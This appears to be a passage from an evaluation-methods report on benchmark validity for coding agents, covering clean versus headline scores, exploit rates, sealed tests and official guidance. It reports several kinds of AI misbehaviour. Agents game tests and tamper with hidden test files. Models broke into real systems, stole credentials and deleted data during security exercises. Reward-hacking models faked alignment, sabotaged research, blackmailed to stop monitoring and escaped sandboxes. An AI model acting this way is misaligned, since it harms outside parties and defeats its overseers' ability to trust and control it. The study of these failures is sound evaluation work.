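*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reviewers with tests. Its 303 repair tasks are built around requirements from real code reviews, such as keeping an interface compatible with older programs. In one task, the code must reject an unsupported data type and name that type in the error message. One set of tests checks the repair, and a second set checks the reviewer's requirement. Of 644 repairs that passed the first set, 221 (34%) failed the second, although the instructions had stated the requirement.

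He and colleagues also ran each model without stating the requirement. Each cell gives the result without it and then with it.

| Model | Passed repair tests | Passed both sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% → 74.9% | 41.3% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% → 66.7% | 38.0% → 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% → 61.7% | 36.3% → 39.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 9.2% | 3.3% → 4.3% |

Stating the requirement lowered the ordinary score and raised the fuller one for every model. A developer who tuned prompts by the ordinary score would leave the requirement out. Each model made only one attempt per task in each condition, so the small differences mean little. The 34% figure is too high to apply to everyday work, because He and colleagues kept only tasks in which a natural repair could break the requirement.

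Records of real use also show lower success rates than benchmarks do. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) cites a dataset of 456,000 pull requests by coding agents, with acceptance rates from 35% to 64%. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 70% at the time. The jobs differ from the benchmark's tasks, so lenient tests don't explain the whole gap.

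If only a share v of clean passes is usable, the rule becomes vC + gX, and the break-even value of 0.73 applies to g/v. This strengthens the case for copying, because g/v rises as v falls. METR's maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches but only about half that share of the agents' passing patches. By that measure, a faithful copy of the published fix is worth about two of an agent's own passing patches.

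It is probably the best argument for the view that resourcefulness is itself a capability. Jain accepts that broad access may be part of the task in some evaluations. But a test on old public bugs can't separate skill at searching from the luck of having the answer online. Evaluators who want to measure resourcefulness can use private code and leave the agent's tools on, so that searching can turn up documentation or a similar problem but not the answer.

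### Usefulness: a sealed or private test

For ordinary work on new problems, a sealed or private held-out test is the best available measure. It does not depend on a monitor's accuracy, and it gives the model credit for tasks it can solve itself, even if it would copy the answers when they were available.

A private test also avoids the two weaknesses of sealing (missing documentation and remembered fixes). But outsiders can't check it, and its owner may be a company that sells a model.

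The harness can affect a score more than a leak does. Gorinova and colleagues list results for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, that range from 58.0% to 79.8% depending on the harness. That 21.8-point spread is larger than the 14 points Opus 4.8 Max lost when Cursor sealed SWE-Bench Pro. A buyer should therefore run the sealed test in the harness its own staff will use.

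### Dangerous capabilities: the upper bound

For someone deciding whether a model could help criminals break into computer networks, underestimating the model's ability is riskier than overestimating it. The natural measure is therefore the upper bound, which counts passes obtained through exploits as successes. Attackers don't care whether they use the method the test's designer intended. The agents that crashed CVE-Bench servers without using the intended vulnerability failed the exercise, but they showed that they could take down a server.

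An upper bound can be far too high. A developer who acted on METR's figure of over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol might have withheld a model that was not far beyond its rivals. Finding the published walkthrough of a security challenge is also weak evidence that a model can attack a system nobody has written about. A sensible compromise is to count an exploit as a success if a real attacker could do the same, and otherwise to rerun the task in a sealed environment. The upper bound can also be too low if the model hides its ability or lacks tools that an attacker would give it.

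### Unsupervised access: the exploit rate

The exploit rate matters more than X when deciding whether to deploy an agent that works overnight with a company's passwords, because the agent can do damage on tasks it fails as well as on tasks it passes. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, agents attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 tasks that its developers audited, but no exploit earned a reward. X was therefore zero, and the identical headline and clean scores did not reveal the attempts. Attempted exploits used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, which may be part of why agents try them.

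In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

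Such actions are so rare that an ordinary exploit rate is a poor guide to them. The first three incidents involved six runs, which Anthropic found by searching about 141,000, a rate of roughly one in 23,500. If a model attempts no exploits in 731 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.4% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate of one in 23,500 would take about 70,000 runs without an exploit.

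The rate also depends heavily on the situation. When Anthropic recreated one of these exercises in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Recreating a dangerous situation is more informative than averaging over thousands of harmless ones, but the developer has to think of the situation first. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a security exercise that contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real and couldn't be solved within its limits, and they did not reveal misbehaviour this severe.

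### Worst-group accuracy: errors that fall on identifiable people

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 500 belong to a minority group. One model correctly diagnoses 96% of the majority and 70% of the minority. A second correctly diagnoses 93% of the majority and 88% of the minority. The first model makes 530 mistakes in total and the second makes 725, but the second makes 90 fewer among the minority patients.

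The first model's average accuracy is 2 points higher than the second's, but its worst-group accuracy is 18 points lower. It misdiagnoses 30% of minority patients, who have no way of knowing this. Choosing the second model would reduce that error rate, but 285 more majority patients would get a wrong diagnosis. Statistics cannot determine which harm matters more. One compromise is to set a minimum accuracy for every group and then choose the model with the highest average among those that meet it.

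Worst-group accuracy is also easy to misread when the groups are small. If a developer tests 20 groups of 50 people and the model is truly 90% accurate on all of them, the worst group will typically score about 82% by chance. The measure also covers only the groups that somebody thought to record.

### When exploits spread to other behaviour

Training that rewards exploits can also change how a model behaves outside coding tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in models trained with reinforcement learning on exploitable coding tasks. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models went on to cooperate with malicious actors, fake agreement with their developers' aims and sabotage safety research. Inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy the Anthropic team tried. With it, the models still exploited the tests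 but did not go on to misbehave more widely.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and gave it hints about possible exploits. They averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model would frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Models that had learned to exploit the tests scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across runs. Inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to exploit. The evidence for inoculation is still mixed, because Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in a separate replication.

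Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented exploits as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of exploits and defended that view under challenge, so a developer who relied on asking the model for its opinions would have concluded that the treatment had worked. But after reinforcement learning, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the untreated models.

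In a larger study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 of the company's production training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. But the trained model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader to satisfy or no reward for misbehaving. Unlike the 2025 models, it showed no sign of sabotaging research.

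These results make the exploit rate during training relevant to a release decision, even if the finished model does well on a sealed test. They also show that the exploit rate can't replace a test of wider behaviour, because an inoculated model and an untreated one may both exploit the tests yet differ greatly in their other behaviour. Tests of wider behaviour need to include tasks with a grader, since a model like Qi and colleagues' would look safe on tasks without one.

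### What official guidance says

CAISI's guidance concentrates on whether a score will hold outside the test, which it calls external validity. It adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair by penalising models that keep to the intent of the instructions. It advises evaluators to review the records of attempts, state the rules in the prompt and enforce them. If violations are rare, evaluators can find and discard the affected attempts. Discarding attempts can distort a score, but only slightly when there are few of them. If violations are common, CAISI suggests building a check for them into the scoring and marking those attempts as failures.

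The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers only the most advanced models, asks for tests with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For example, a developer might show internal validity by reducing spurious correlations and inspecting the records of attempts in detail, and external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.

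The chapter also supports using an upper bound for dangerous capabilities. Signatories commit to testing a model at least as skillfully as relevant attackers could, and to reducing the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

One provision could give the wrong result if developers relied on headline scores. A model may count as "similarly safe" to an earlier one, and so avoid some of the testing, if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, including general ones. The Qwen-Turbo trained with a monitor would meet that condition relative to the one trained without if developers compared headline scores, but its clean score is 20 points higher. The chapter's other conditions might prevent this error, including one that the developer knows of no difference in capabilities that would materially increase the risk.

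The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, makes nonbinding recommendations on validating the performance of medical devices. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, says the measures mentioned in the draft include AUROC, sensitivity (the share of sick patients that a device identifies), specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears) and analysis by subgroup. The FDA lists the final version among the guidance it plans to issue. Subgroup results from one hospital may not carry over to the next, as Yang and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

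### Fixing the metric in advance

A developer who waits for the results before choosing a metric can usually find one that favours release. Medical regulation offers a model for avoiding this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer can get a plan for future changes approved along with the device, and the plan includes performance requirements those changes must meet. Signatories to the EU code similarly define their criteria for acceptable risk in a written framework.

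Reporting several measures together also makes it harder to hide a bad one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports the share of answers the grader accepts, the share that are correct, and the share of accepted answers that are exploits. If acceptance rises while correctness falls, training is rewarding exploits, which a report with only one of these figures would not show. For coding agents, the equivalent is to publish the headline score, the clean score and the exploit rate, along with the harness, the network rules and how the evaluators detected exploits.

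Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs in its own new code and is considering Claude Opus 4.8 Max. Before looking at any results, it decides to judge usefulness by the sealed score and to require at least 70%. It also decides that humans must review the agent's work unless its rate of tampering with tests is below a set limit. The figures come from Jain's study of SWE-Bench Pro, and the clean score is derived from the share of passes that retrieved the fix.

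| Measure | Result | Meaning for this company |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | 87.1% | Success when many of the fixes are online |
| Clean score | 32.2% | Success if the agent could solve nothing it had copied |
| Exploit rate | at least 57% | Mostly lookups of public fixes |
| Sealed score | 73.0% | Best estimate for new bugs |

A manager who saw only the headline score would expect 13 failures in every 100 bugs and get about 27. With only the clean score, the manager would reject an agent that meets the company's standard. The sealed score meets that standard narrowly, since the true figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 76% given chance alone. If half of the company's bugs were in outdated public libraries, the estimate would rise to 80%.

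The company cannot decide on access from the exploit rate, because it may be happy for its agent to look up public fixes. Tampering is a separate concern. One agent in the study obtained hidden test files and wrote the expected error text into its answer, but Jain gives no separate rate for such behaviour. The company would have to measure that in its own harness, with its own rules in the prompt. Until then, it can give the agent the repair work but should have a person review every patch.
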